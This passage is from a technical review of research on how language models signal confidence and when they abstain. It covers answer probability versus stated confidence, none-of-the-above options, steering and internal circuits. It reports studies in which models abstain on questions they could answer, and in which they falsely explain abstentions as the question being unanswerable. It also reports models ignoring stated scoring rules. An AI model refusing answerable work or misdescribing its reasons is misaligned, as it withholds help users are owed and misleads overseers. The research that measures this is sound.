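| GPT-4o | 0.266 | 0.257 | 0.037 | 0.546 | 0.746 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.241 | 0.388 | 0.033 | 0.533 | 0.631 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 0.159 | 0.242 | 0.107 | 0.559 | 0.681 |
| Qwen 80B | 0.187 | 0.290 | 0.079 | 0.604 | 0.703 |

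The probability ranked right answers above wrong ones better than stated confidence did in all four models. It was better calibrated only after a temperature adjustment fitted on labelled questions. Before that, it was worse calibrated than the stated confidence classes in three models and about equally bad in GPT-4o. Mapping each class to its observed accuracy also cut the calibration error of stated confidence, to between 0.001 and 0.032, but left its AUROC unchanged.

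The AUROC of 0.90 given for GPT-4o in the paper's main text is from the calibration fit. In the comparison on the test questions, it is 0.746. With four options, a temperature can change the AUROC, as the pair of images in the previous section showed, but the paper omits the AUROC of the original probabilities on the grounds that it can't. A guard that uses unadjusted probabilities may therefore do better or worse than the last column suggests.

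The correlation between stated confidence and answer probabilities was only 0.32 to 0.43, so many answers could have high stated confidence even when the model's probabilities only weakly favored them.

#### Adding a fifth option

In the second phase, the same questions came with a fifth option for abstaining. The prompt included a warning that it was "better to be safe than sorry" and that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them had one. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions, got 30.0% right and 13.4% wrong. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 63.7% to 69.1%.

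That gain is small, given that GPT-4o withheld more than half of its answers. Right answers fell from 637 to 300 and wrong ones from 363 to 134. If GPT-4o would otherwise have repeated its earlier picks, about 60% of the answers it withheld were right, slightly below its overall accuracy of 63.7%. Used as a yes/no score for correctness, its abstention would have an AUROC of about 0.55. This is an estimate, because some picks changed between phases, but it is much closer to the figure for stated confidence than to the one for answer probability.

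Kumaran and colleagues then modelled the chance of abstaining as a logistic function of the probability that GPT-4o had given its chosen answer in the first phase. GPT-4o assigned this probability before it was offered the option to abstain, so the option could not have affected it. They found an implicit threshold of about 77%, the level at which GPT-4o abstained half the time. The transition was gradual, so at 20 percentage points below the threshold GPT-4o would still answer about a quarter of the time, and at 20 points above, it would still abstain about a quarter of the time. The threshold depends on which other predictors the regression includes. With the first-phase probability as the only predictor, the published coefficients give a threshold of 56% (2.746/4.871).

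The answer probability might have been only a proxy for something else, such as the question's difficulty. To test this, the researchers added three kinds of measure to their analysis: GPT-4o's accuracy over 20 runs with the options shuffled, a score for how easily a Wikipedia search found relevant text, and numerical summaries of the question's wording. The effect of answer probability was about ten times as large as that of any of these. But answer probability alone gave a pseudo-R² of only 0.106, where 0 means no better than a constant, so most of the variation in abstention remained unexplained.

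The other models behaved similarly but had very different thresholds, so a caller who leaves abstention to the model gets a threshold that depends on the model. The halfway point was about 38% for Gemma, 68% for Qwen and 74% for DeepSeek, which abstained on 82% of the questions. The researchers left out a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, because it abstained only 4% of the time.

#### Steering the confidence signal

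A correlation between confidence and abstention doesn't show that one causes the other. In the third phase, the researchers tested for causation in Gemma 3 27B, whose internal activations are publicly accessible. They chose 50 questions that the model had answered correctly. On 25 of them, the best real option was far more probable than the abstention option, and on the other 25 the margin was small. They subtracted the average activations for the second group from those for the first to get a "high confidence" direction. They then added this direction to the model's activations, or subtracted it, while the model worked through 500 other questions.

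Without steering, Gemma abstained about 28% of the time. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. Accuracy among the answers it gave changed much less, falling from 59.2% to 53.7% as coverage rose from 33.5% to 93%. Steering changed how readily Gemma answered, but the answers it withheld were not much worse than the ones it gave.

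Kumaran and colleagues used a mediation analysis, which splits an effect among its possible routes, to study how steering changed abstention. Steering might shift probability from the abstention option to the real options, or it might change how the model turns a given level of confidence into a decision. They attributed 67.1% of the effect to the shift in probability and 26.2% to the change in decision rule. The 67.1% is partly a result of the method. Gemma always gave its most probable option, and the measured shift includes the probability of the abstention option, so the shift comes close to measuring the decision itself. The steering result doesn't depend on this split and is good evidence that an internal confidence signal causes abstention.

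#### Telling the model which threshold to use

In the fourth phase, the prompt told the model to answer only if its confidence exceeded a threshold, which ran from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. Abstention rose with the threshold, but the models didn't apply it as written. For GPT-4o, the threshold at which it abstained half the time was roughly

T = 1.80 × confidence − 97.6

with both in percent. A model that followed the instruction would have T equal to its confidence. With a confidence of 80%, GPT-4o reached the halfway point at a threshold of 46%, and with 60% it reached it at about 10%. A higher threshold made the released answers only slightly more accurate, by about 1.1 percentage points for every ten points of threshold.

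The first version of this prompt had little effect on Gemma, which abstained on under 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers generated 20 rewordings and used the one that made Gemma abstain every time at a threshold of 100%. A guard outside the model compares a number with a threshold the same way however the prompt is worded, although the wording can still change the number.

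#### What stated confidence added

Stated confidence was worse than answer probability at identifying right answers, but it helped to predict abstention even when the statistical model already included answer probability. Adding stated confidence raised the pseudo-R² for all four language models, including from 0.153 to 0.215 for GPT-4o.

Gemma's activations just before it answered also helped predict whether it would abstain (AUROC 0.75), even after the researchers controlled for stated confidence, all four option probabilities, the top-two margin and the entropy. No measure of the distribution's concentration could have captured this extra information. It might not have improved decisions about when the model should abstain, though, because the same activations identified correct answers with an AUROC of at most 0.59, about the same as the answer probability.

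### Stated confidence tracks commitment

In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (June 2026) directly tested what stated confidence measures. The model first answered a question and rated its confidence, with no mention of abstaining. It then saw its answer again and decided whether to commit, which would show the answer to a fictitious user, or to abstain, which would replace it with "I don't know". This makes it possible to compare how well the same score predicts the later decision and whether the answer was right. Kumaran defines the decision–truth gap as the AUROC for the decision minus the AUROC for correctness.

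The table covers four models that answered without written reasoning, on the four-option factual questions and on MMLU-Pro, a harder test with ten options.

| | Stated, in words | Stated, as a number | Answer probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC for correctness, range | 0.53 to 0.65 | 0.51 to 0.68 | 0.62 to 0.80 |
| Decision–truth gap, median | +0.13 | +0.20 | +0.02 |

The median for numbers leaves out Gemma 4 31B on MMLU-Pro, because it wrote 100 more than 98% of the time.

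A positive gap alone doesn't show that stated confidence contains anything besides evidence about correctness. If a model's stated confidence were a noisy estimate of being right, and the model committed whenever that estimate exceeded 70%, stated confidence would predict commitment perfectly but correctness only roughly. To tell the two explanations apart, Kumaran removed from stated confidence whatever the answer probability could account for. If the remainder were only noise, it should predict neither outcome. It predicted the decision with a median AUROC of 0.64 and correctness with 0.49, slightly worse than chance. When Kumaran instead removed stated confidence from the answer probability, the remainder still predicted both correctness (0.69) and the decision (0.63).

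The argument depends on the answer probability being a good proxy for the model's evidence. That is reasonable here, because the answer probability was the best available predictor of correctness. Any evidence it missed would stay in the remainder and should have made the remainder better at identifying right answers, but it didn't.

Gemma 4's activations fit the same account. From activations immediately after the answer, before any mention of abstaining, a simple classifier could predict whether the model would abstain with an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.66 for predicting whether the answer was correct. Steering the model along the part of the stated-confidence direction not shared with answer probability also changed how often it abstained.

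A guard that sets a threshold on stated confidence therefore tends to release the answers the model would have committed to anyway. If the model commits to a wrong department, its stated confidence will often be high for the same reason.

#### Models that reason first

The advantage of answer probability was less consistent in models that write out their reasoning before answering. Kumaran tested four of these, including Gemini 3 Flash and gpt-oss-120B, on four benchmarks. Stated confidence predicted commitment better than it predicted correctness in 15 of the 16 model-benchmark combinations, with a median gap of +0.16. But in four of the seven combinations where both signals were available, stated confidence predicted correctness better than answer probability did.

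This is probably because the reasoning settles the answer before the model writes the option letter. A model might weigh billing against shipping for a page, conclude "billing", and then give the letter for billing a probability of 0.99. The distribution then mostly reflects that conclusion. A caller who wants to use it to decide when the model should abstain should test it separately with reasoning on, instead of reusing a threshold set with reasoning off.

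### Whether decisions respond to penalties

If a model acted on its confidence, making errors more expensive should make it abstain more. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, built a test of this called RiskEval. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses λ points, and the prompt gives the value of λ. By Chow's rule, answering pays when

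c ≥ λ/(1 + λ)

where c is the chance of being right, because an abstention costs 1 point and a wrong answer 1 + λ compared with a right one. The threshold is 0.50 when λ is 1, 0.91 when it is 10 and 0.99 when it is 100.

The experiments covered ten models from 2025, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, on school arithmetic, graduate-level science questions and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. Raising the penalty for wrong answers as far as 100 hardly changed how often the models abstained. Their stated confidence also stayed flat, as it should, because the penalty doesn't affect whether an answer is right. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

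Wang and colleagues then applied the formula outside the model, comparing its stated confidence with the threshold λ/(1 + λ). On Humanity's Last Exam with penalties of 10 or more, this improved the scores of all ten models. GPT-5-nano's penalty-adjusted score rose from −0.688 to −0.004, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from −0.775 to −0.462. None of the ten reached 0, the score for never answering. Gemini 2.5 Flash stated an average confidence of 0.85 with a calibration error of 0.73, so many of its wrong answers passed even a strict threshold. GPT-5-nano stated an average confidence of 0.51, and its score came close to 0 because nearly all its answers fell below the threshold and were withheld.

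So an external rule made better use of stated confidence than the models did, but it couldn't correct confidence figures that were far too high. The test didn't include answer probabilities, and a rule based on them might have done better or worse on these questions.

### Abstaining often without following the threshold

Kumaran's models abstained more when the prompt raised the threshold, while the RiskEval models hardly reacted to a higher penalty. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, helps explain both results by separating the effect of inviting a model to abstain from the effect of the threshold. The prompts stated a scoring rule that gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and t for an abstention, so answering has the higher expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds t. Moon tested 12 versions of four open model families, with 3 to 8 billion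 parameters, on short factual questions without multiple-choice options.

With the threshold t at 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of the questions on average. Telling them to reply only with the answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. Raising t from 0.5 to 0.9, which makes the rule stricter, lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with that instruction and by 5.5 points without it. Some models also abstained on questions at one threshold but answered them at a higher one, on up to 40% of a model's questions. A model with fixed beliefs that followed the stated rule could not do this.

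Because the models might have had no usable estimate of their chance of being right, Moon supplied one. The prompt showed the model its own answer, gave the probability that it was correct, stated the rule and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means applying it exactly, the average score was 0.037. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31, but raising the threshold still barely changed how often they abstained on questions of their own.

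Moon also tried an external threshold. After the model had answered, Moon asked in a fresh conversation whether the answer was correct, giving two lettered options. The score was the probability of the letter for "correct", averaged over both orders of the options. Moon recalibrated this score on labelled questions and released the answer if the recalibrated score exceeded t. The table compares this guard with the "I abstain" line.

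| Threshold t | Coverage, "I abstain" line | Coverage, external guard | Accuracy, "I abstain" line | Accuracy, external guard | Guard's score advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 7% | 46% | 82% | 71% | +0.067 |
| 0.75 | 9% | 17% | 84% | 82% | +0.004 |
| 0.90 | 8% | 4% | 81% | 89% | +0.006 |

The threshold affects the guard's coverage but not the prompt's. The guard's benefit was clear only at a threshold of 0.50, where the prompt made the models withhold many answers worth giving. When Moon compared the two at equal coverage, the guard was not clearly better at selecting which answers to release, so most of its gain came from releasing a more appropriate number of answers.

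The guard needed recalibration, which did not always transfer between datasets. Without it, the guard scored 0.650 at a threshold of 0.75, below the 0.75 a model would score by never answering. A mapping fitted on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and applied to PopQA, which includes many questions about obscure subjects, also scored worse than never answering at that threshold. The mapping fitted on PopQA was cautious when applied to TriviaQA and did well at a threshold of 0.50.

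### How the measurement changes the comparison

*Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) shows that the probability of an answer, which all of these comparisons treat as a single number, depends heavily on how researchers measure it. The choice of measure can even change whether the probability or the model's stated confidence is the better signal. Kim and Kang kept each model's answer, stated confidence and correctness label fixed, and changed only how they measured the probability. They tested five open models on four datasets, for 20 combinations. Most of the answers were short free text, whose probability they computed as the geometric mean of the token probabilities.

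The text in front of the answer made the largest difference. The answer's probability had an average AUROC of 0.568 when it was measured after the bare question, compared with 0.702 for stated confidence. The AUROC for probability rose to 0.757 when it was measured after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. The better signal switched in 8 of the 20 combinations by a margin that the confidence intervals supported. Most of the change came from the instructions in the prompt. Moving the marker "Answer:" from the end of the user's message to the start of the model's reply had little effect.

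The measured probability also depends on which answer string is scored. A dataset's reference answer may be "United States" where the model wrote "the US". When the two differ, the reference's probability doesn't measure how sure the model was of its own answer. Scoring the reference instead of the model's own words, in the prompt that produced those words, lowered the average probability by 0.458. Using only the first token's probability instead of the average over all tokens had a smaller effect, changing the AUROC difference between the two signals by 0.070 after the bare question and 0.026 after the original prompt.

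Stated confidence has its own measurement problems. Kim and Kang gave models an answer and asked for the probability that it was correct. Using the standard name instead of an equally correct alias raised the stated probability by 0.114, while replacing a plausible wrong answer with the right one raised it by only 0.056. The right answer got a lower probability than the wrong one in 22% of these right-wrong pairs, and the same probability in 46%. On questions a model had got wrong, it gave its own wrong answer a probability 0.044 higher than it gave another model's wrong answer.

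This objection weakens general claims about which signal is better for free text. It matters less when the model picks from a list and answers with one letter, because the string is fixed and there is only one token to read. In that format, changing the prompt moved the difference in AUROC by 0.043 on average and never changed which signal was better. In the four-phase study, probability led stated confidence by 0.10 to 0.20, so a shift of that size wouldn't have reversed the result for any of its four models. Kim and Kang's main models have only 7 to 9 billion parameters, though, so the size of the shift may be different in GPT-4o.

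Even when the answers are letters, a guard should use probabilities measured with the production prompt. In the free-text tests, the average probability of the same answers was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the original prompt, so a threshold of 0.50 chosen for one prompt would make little sense for the other.

### Choosing a signal, or using both

When a model picks from a list without reasoning first, its answer probability is a better score than its stated confidence for deciding when it should abstain. The probability ranked right answers above wrong ones more reliably in both Kumaran studies, and the main objection to such comparisons is weakest in this format. But the raw probabilities can be as overconfident as the model's stated confidence, so the threshold for abstaining has to be set using labelled cases.

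Stated confidence is still useful because it is the only score available from a single call to many commercial models, and it usually ranks answers somewhat better than chance. With reasoning models, it may even work better than the probabilities they assign. But a high figure partly reflects the model's tendency to commit to an answer, and the wording of the question can change the figure a lot.

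Adding stated confidence to the answer probability seems to help little when the model doesn't reason first. Kumaran fitted statistical models that predicted correctness from both signals. The probability alone accounted for 42% to 87% of what these models explained, while the stated measures uniquely accounted for a median of 2%. A rule that withholds an answer whenever either signal is low would mainly add abstentions where the model stated low confidence, and many of those answers are right.

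Combining stated confidence with probabilities looks more useful if the stated figures are first scaled to total no more than 1, much as softmax makes probabilities sum to 1. Wang and Stengel-Eskin ask for the model's confidence in each rival answer separately and divide each figure by the total if it exceeds 1. Suppose the ticket gets 0.90 for billing, 0.80 for shipping, 0.20 for technical support and 0.10 for sales. The total is 2.00, so billing's confidence falls to 0.45. They then average this with the share of repeated samples that gave the same answer. If billing's share matched its choice probability of 0.34, the result would be about 0.40, well below the stated 0.90.

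The method does not rescale probabilities that sum to less than 1. A job application that got 0.05 for each of the four departments would keep those scores, whereas softmax without a none option would raise each to 0.25. Compared with the best alternative on each dataset, the combined score lowered calibration error by an average of 0.077 on open-ended trivia questions and 0.092 on open-ended factual questions. It also did better with ten calls to the model than repeated sampling did with 100.

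In those tests, the models wrote both the answers and the rival answers. When a model chooses from a list, the other options serve as the rivals, which makes the method easier to apply, but it still needs a separate question for each option. A team can check whether the extra questions are worthwhile by comparing error rates at the same coverage on its own labelled cases, first using the answer probability alone and then using the combined score.

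## Experiments that add a none option

The probability a model gives to a none option may be a poor measure of uncertainty, because the model might pick that option either when no listed answer is correct or when it can't tell which one is. When a model sorts tickets by department, for example, "none of these" is right for a job application that fits no department but, strictly speaking, wrong for a ticket whose department the model can't identify. "Unknown" could cover both cases. Researchers have tried both kinds of wording, and models pick the option too rarely in some tests and too often in others.

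### Early tests of "none of the above"

The first results came from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), which replaced the last option of multiple-choice questions with "none of the above". The new option was the right answer whenever the option it replaced had been right. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was well calibrated on the ordinary questions. The change cut the model's accuracy sharply and made its calibration much worse, because it was biased against "none of the above" and chose it too rarely. Putting 20 solved examples in the prompt didn't help.

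They suggest this is because a model choosing among concrete options only has to compare them with each other, but to choose "none of the above" it has to judge whether each one is right. The same model did well when they showed it one proposed answer at a time and asked whether it was true or false, which supports asking a separate yes/no question about each department.

Later tests found the same weakness in many other models. *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) reports that all the models except GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini consistently failed to pick "none of the above" when it replaced the right answer. In *None of the Others* (2025), a similar replacement lowered accuracy by 10% to 92.5%, and some models did worse than random guessing.

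Feng, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Hallucinate, Abstain*, added "none of the above" to every question and counted a model as abstaining if it picked that option. They scored each method by the share of questions on which the decision to answer or abstain was right. With Mistral-7B, a threshold on token probability scored higher than the none option on all four tasks, for example 0.608 to 0.528 on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions. With ChatGPT, the threshold scored higher on three of the four. The none option had the practical advantage of needing no labelled questions to set a threshold.

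### Adding "Unknown" to true/false questions

Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, found the opposite fault and named it Abstention Inflation. Their 2026 revision tests DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Each question gives premises and a conclusion, and the model must say whether the conclusion is true or false. Half the questions come from FLD, a synthetic set of formal logic problems, and half from FOLIO, whose premises are in natural language. Every conclusion in the main test is definitely true or definitely false.

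Adding "Unknown" as a third option lowered accuracy by 19.8 percentage points on average, and the models chose it on 34.5% of questions. The calculation for the last column of the table is explained below.

| Model and dataset | Accuracy without "Unknown" | Accuracy with it | Chose "Unknown" | Implied share of guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, FLD | 78.4% | 53.0% | 42.4% | 43.2% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, FLD | 61.9% | 23.2% | 69.4% | 76.2% |
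| Gemini, FLD | 76.5% | 54.1% | 38.6% | 47.0% |
| DeepSeek, FOLIO | 87.0% | 75.4% | 19.4% | 26.0% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, FOLIO | 84.2% | 72.0% | 22.2% | 31.6% |
| Gemini, FOLIO | 88.0% | 79.2% | 15.4% | 24.0% |

The wording of the option had little effect. Ling and colleagues replaced "Unknown" with "Indeterminate" and "I don't know", and then with the unrelated words "Triangular" and "Cerulean". Models chose the unrelated words nearly as often, and no rate changed by more than 6.2 points. In some cases, they chose "Cerulean" slightly less often than "Unknown". One model's response described using "Cerulean" as "a placeholder for uncertainty".

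Ling and colleagues conclude that the extra option itself triggers the abstention, whatever it is called. The placeholder remark also fits a simpler explanation, that the model is unsure and picks whichever option is left over. To decide between the two, we would need to know whether the models could have answered the questions they abstained on.

#### How many of the abandoned questions the models knew

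When Ling and colleagues removed "Unknown" and asked the abandoned questions again, the models got about 66% right. Guessing would give 50%. Suppose that a model either knows an answer or tosses a coin, and that it knows a share α of the abandoned questions. Its accuracy on them is then α + (1 − α)/2, so

α = 2 × 0.66 − 1 = 0.32

On this estimate, the models could answer about a third of the questions they abstained on without guessing. Ling and colleagues treat that as a lower bound on the share of abstentions that don't come from real uncertainty, but the bound depends on the coin-toss assumption. A model with a 66% chance of being right on each of these questions would also score 66%, and a guard with a threshold of 0.70 would correctly withhold all of its answers.

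The drop in accuracy is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model can lose accuracy just by no longer guessing. A model that can prove 60% of the conclusions and guesses the rest, getting half of those right, has an accuracy of 80%. If it instead chooses "Unknown" whenever it has no proof, its accuracy falls to 60%.

The table's last column estimates how often the models guessed when "Unknown" wasn't an option. It again assumes that half of all guesses are right, so the share of guesses is twice the error rate. In all six cases, the models chose "Unknown" less often than this estimate. Ling and colleagues call GPT-5.4-nano on FLD the clearest single case against genuine uncertainty, because it abstained on more questions than it had answered correctly without the option. But its accuracy without the option was 61.9%, not far above chance, and when it had to answer the questions it had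 abstained on, it got only 52.5% right, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. The evidence for inflation is stronger elsewhere: the recovery rate reached 83.4% for one combination of model and dataset, which by the formula means that the model knew two thirds of the answers it gave up.

The models seem to have abstained about as often as their uncertainty justified, but partly on the wrong questions. They did respond to whether a question had an answer, choosing "Unknown" 85.1% of the time on a separate set of conclusions that the premises neither prove nor disprove. They also chose it more often on proofs with more steps.

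The models were poor at explaining their abstentions. When asked whether they had abstained because of their own inability or because the question was objectively unanswerable, they chose the second reason in 94.6% to 100% of cases, even though all of those questions had answers. A caller therefore can't rely on a model's explanation to tell whether the correct option was missing or the model didn't know the answer.

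### Why the effect nearly vanished with four options

Ling and colleagues also added "Unknown" to four sets of four-option exam questions. Accuracy fell by only 1.2 points, and no model chose "Unknown" on more than 7.4% of the questions in any set.

This is partly because some questions were easy and the models already got most of them right. But that doesn't explain the result on LogiQA, a set of logical reasoning questions, where GPT-5.4-nano got only 50.6% right and chose "Unknown" on 5.6%. On FLD, it got 61.9% right and chose "Unknown" on 69.4%. No single rule for converting how often the model chooses "Unknown" into a level of uncertainty can fit both results.

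The answer format isn't the cause either, since relabelling the true/false options as A, B and C changed the abstention rate by at most 6.3 points. The more likely cause is what the questions lead a model to expect. Premises may well leave a conclusion undetermined, so a third answer is natural there, whereas the answer to an exam question is normally among the options. If this is right, a router's use of "none of these" will depend on whether the prompt makes it seem plausible that a message belongs to no department.

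Larger effects occur with four options. In the four-phase study by Kumaran and colleagues, GPT-4o chose a fifth option, to abstain, on more than half of the questions, but those questions were hard and the prompt encouraged caution. Small models can choose to abstain almost regardless of the question. Rath (2026), in *What the Abstention Option Measures*, added "Cannot be determined" to questions that always had an answer. On a set of four-option science questions, SmolLM2-360M chose it 93.4% of the time and OLMo-2-1B chose it 58.8% of the time.

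Rath also found that training can create the habit, which he calls option capture. He fine-tuned SmolLM2-1.7B on a mixture in which 7% of the examples showed a model picking the "unknown" letter on questions about social bias. The model still got 75% of easy science questions right when they had no abstention option, compared with 76% before the training. When the option was included, the model chose it 95.4% of the time and its accuracy fell to 4%. Fine-tuning Phi-3.5-mini on ordinary instructions had a similar but smaller effect, raising its use of the option on harder science questions from 3.5% to 20.1%. A team that fine-tunes its router therefore has to retest the none option, even if accuracy without it hasn't changed.

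### Removing the right answer

Every question in Rath's test and in the main test by Ling and colleagues had a valid answer on its list, so every abstention was unnecessary. In *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, Kim and Jung (2026) instead removed the right option from ten-option mathematics questions in MMLU-Pro and let the models either pick one of the other nine or write "ABSTAIN".

Removing the labelled answer can still leave a valid answer among the options. One question asked for the ratio of 15 toucans to 60 parrots, and its options included both "1:04", the labelled answer, and "15:60". Kim and Jung excluded 72 questions because another option might also be right and 47 because of label errors, which left 1,118.

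A model might pick a wrong option simply because it can't solve the problem. To rule this out, they looked separately at questions that the model had answered correctly three times out of three with the right option present. They also compared three instructions:

- The first gave the scoring rule, which was 4 points for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, and told the model to maximise its expected score.
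- The second gave the same rule and told the model to abstain if it was unsure.
- The third gave the same rule and told the model to abstain if none of the choices was correct.

The table shows how often the models still picked an invalid option on questions they had reliably solved.

| Model | Scoring rule only | "If you are unsure" | "If none is correct" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 23.5% | 21.5% | 12.8% |
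| GPT-5-nano | 23.4% | 20.8% | 15.5% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 41.1% | 48.2% | 27.6% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 75.7% | 65.0% | 45.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.2% | 32.5% | 9.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 21.7% | 22.8% | 13.6% |

Telling the models that there might be no correct option reduced invalid picks in every model. Telling them to abstain when unsure helped much less, and in three models it slightly or clearly increased invalid picks. This makes sense because a model that has solved the problem may be sure of its answer even though that answer isn't on the list.

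Even with the best instruction, GPT-5 picked an invalid option on 10.2% of the questions it had reliably solved, and Claude Sonnet 5 on 19.4%. The problem was worse on a smaller set of questions from several subjects, where GPT-5-mini's rate was 42.2%.

Two of GPT-5-mini's answers show how this happens. It correctly calculated an infinite sum as about 1.582, then picked 1.618 because it was the closest remaining option. In a question about graphs, it worked out that the answer was 3, but 3 was not listed, so it reinterpreted the question as a related problem whose answer, 6, was. In both cases the model had the information it needed to abstain, but it gave the list more weight than its own result.

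Kim and Jung also tested penalties of −0.5, −1 and −2 for a wrong answer, using the third instruction. The rate of invalid picks barely changed, and for GPT-5-mini it was 13.1%, 12.8% and 13.2%. This is weaker evidence that models ignore penalties than the RiskEval results, which used penalties of up to 100. With 4 points for a right answer, guessing raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right exceeds 0.11, 0.20 or 0.33, depending on the penalty. A model should abstain at all three penalties if it recognizes that no option is right, but if it treats the question as misprinted, it may be confident enough to answer at all three.

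The study didn't let the models abstain when the right option was on the list, so the results don't show how many right answers the third instruction would have lost. The results also cover only the models' picks, not their answer probabilities. An abstention rule based on those probabilities might catch some of the invalid picks, but a model whose reasoning has wrongly led to 1.618 may give that option's letter a very high probability.

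### Where abstention arises inside a model

Ling and colleagues used a technique called the logit lens to look for the point at which "Unknown" gains its probability. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and normally only the last layer's result becomes a probability for each word. The logit lens applies the same conversion to every layer's result to estimate roughly which word the model would produce if it stopped there.

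They applied this to three versions of Olmo-3-7B, an open model, on FLD questions with and without the "Unknown" option. The option made little difference until the last 8 of 33 layers. Over those layers, it raised the log probability of "Unknown" by an average of 13.9 in a version fine-tuned on instructions, 4.7 in the base version and 0.6 in a version trained with reinforcement learning alone. They infer that the effect comes mainly from instruction tuning. Tests on Gemma 4 models partly support this, since instruction tuning increased abstention in the two smaller sizes but made little difference in the two larger ones.

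The claim that later layers override a right answer held in the middle layers goes further than the evidence. The word's probability is expected to rise once the prompt lists it as an allowed answer. Ling and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that they never read "true" or "false" from the middle layers, and infer that the answer is there mainly from the 66% recovery rate. The models' written reasoning is also inconclusive. On abandoned questions, a separate classifier judged that it pointed to the right answer in 40.6% of cases and to the opposite one in 37.4%, which is no better than an even split.

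A comparison of two groups of questions is more useful for a guard. The model answered the first group correctly until "Unknown" was available. It got the second group wrong without the option and didn't switch to "Unknown" when it could. In the instruction-tuned version, the log probability of "Unknown" differed between the groups by only 1.0, which is small compared with the rise caused by adding the option. A threshold on this probability is therefore unlikely to separate lost right answers from errors well.

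#### The commit-abstain margin

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied the same decision in open questions, where there is no list. They sorted the possible first tokens of a reply into those that begin an abstention, such as "I don't know", and all the others. The commit-abstain margin is

Δ = (highest logit among committing tokens) − (highest logit among abstaining tokens)

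A positive margin means that the model's top committing token is more probable than its top abstaining token. On one unanswerable question, Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of 3.25, so its top committing token was about 26 times as probable as its top abstaining one. For a list of options, the equivalent is the log ratio of the best real option to none, log(p_best/p_none), which has the same sign as the margin over none.

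Nguyen and colleagues measured the margin in ten models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on three sets of answerable and unanswerable questions. The margin's sign matched what the model then wrote 97.6% of the time. For telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones, the margin had an average AUROC of 0.811 (range 0.640 to 0.913), but it was still positive on 27% of the unanswerable questions. The study didn't test whether the margin detects wrong answers to answerable questions.

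To find the parts of a model that produce the margin, the researchers attached an adjustable gate to each attention head and each feed-forward block, the two kinds of component in a layer. They fitted the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. Then they repeated the fitting with pressure to open every gate, and again with pressure to close every gate. A component whose gate stayed open under pressure to close promotes commitment to an answer, and one whose gate stayed closed under pressure to open promotes abstention. Most gates moved in the direction of the pressure. Components whose gates did not made up a median of 5.2% of the total.

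The components that promote commitment tend to be in earlier layers. When a model did abstain, its margin typically rose until about 80% of the way through the layers, then fell sharply. In Olmo, "Unknown" gained its probability at roughly the same depth. The decision may start earlier, though, because *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that changing the activations in the middle layers of two small models was enough to control abstention.

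Interventions support a causal role for these components. Amplifying the abstention components by a factor of up to 3 reduced wrongful answers on unanswerable questions from 29.6% to 19.7%, but raised wrongful abstentions on answerable ones from 32.0% to 41.5%. Amplifying the commitment components had the opposite effect. Both interventions mostly shifted the point at which the model abstains, as the steering experiment on Gemma did.

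Nguyen and colleagues got better results by training a small classifier on each component's separate contribution to the margin. AUROC on held-out questions rose from 0.782 for the margin alone to 0.864, and wrongful abstentions fell from 32.0% to 12.7%. Accuracy rose by 12.2 points, although some of that may come from tuning the classifier's threshold, since they left the margin's threshold at zero. Threshold tuning can't explain the higher AUROC, which suggests that summing the contributions into one preference for or against abstaining discards information about whether the question is answerable. A guard can recover that information only with access to the model's activations and a set of labelled questions.

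### Restricting the output to valid names

Software that routes requests to tools often restricts the model's output to names on a list, so that the model can't invent a tool or reply in an unusable format. Lee (2026), in *Repair, Not Improvement*, tested how this restriction affects abstention, using 200 pairs of problems from MetaTool, a set of tool-choice problems. Both problems in a pair have the same user request and offer ten tools, but only one of them includes a suitable tool. Lee prompted the model to answer "None" if no tool applied, and always included "None" in the list of allowed outputs.

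The table shows the restriction's effect on accuracy, in percentage points, compared with free generation. The restriction also limits the reply to one line.

| Qwen3 model and language | Choosing the right tool | Answering "None" when no tool fits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, English | +17.0 | −29.5 |
| 0.6B, Korean | +20.0 | −0.5 |
| 1.7B, English | +11.2 | −26.5 |
| 1.7B, Korean | +10.1 | −24.5 |
| 4B, English | +59.6 | −8.8 |
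| 4B, Korean | +62.7 | +1.5 |

Tool choice improved in all six cases. Abstention got clearly worse in four, and in the other two the change was too small to distinguish from zero. A developer who tested only requests that need a tool would see a large gain without noticing that abstention had got worse.

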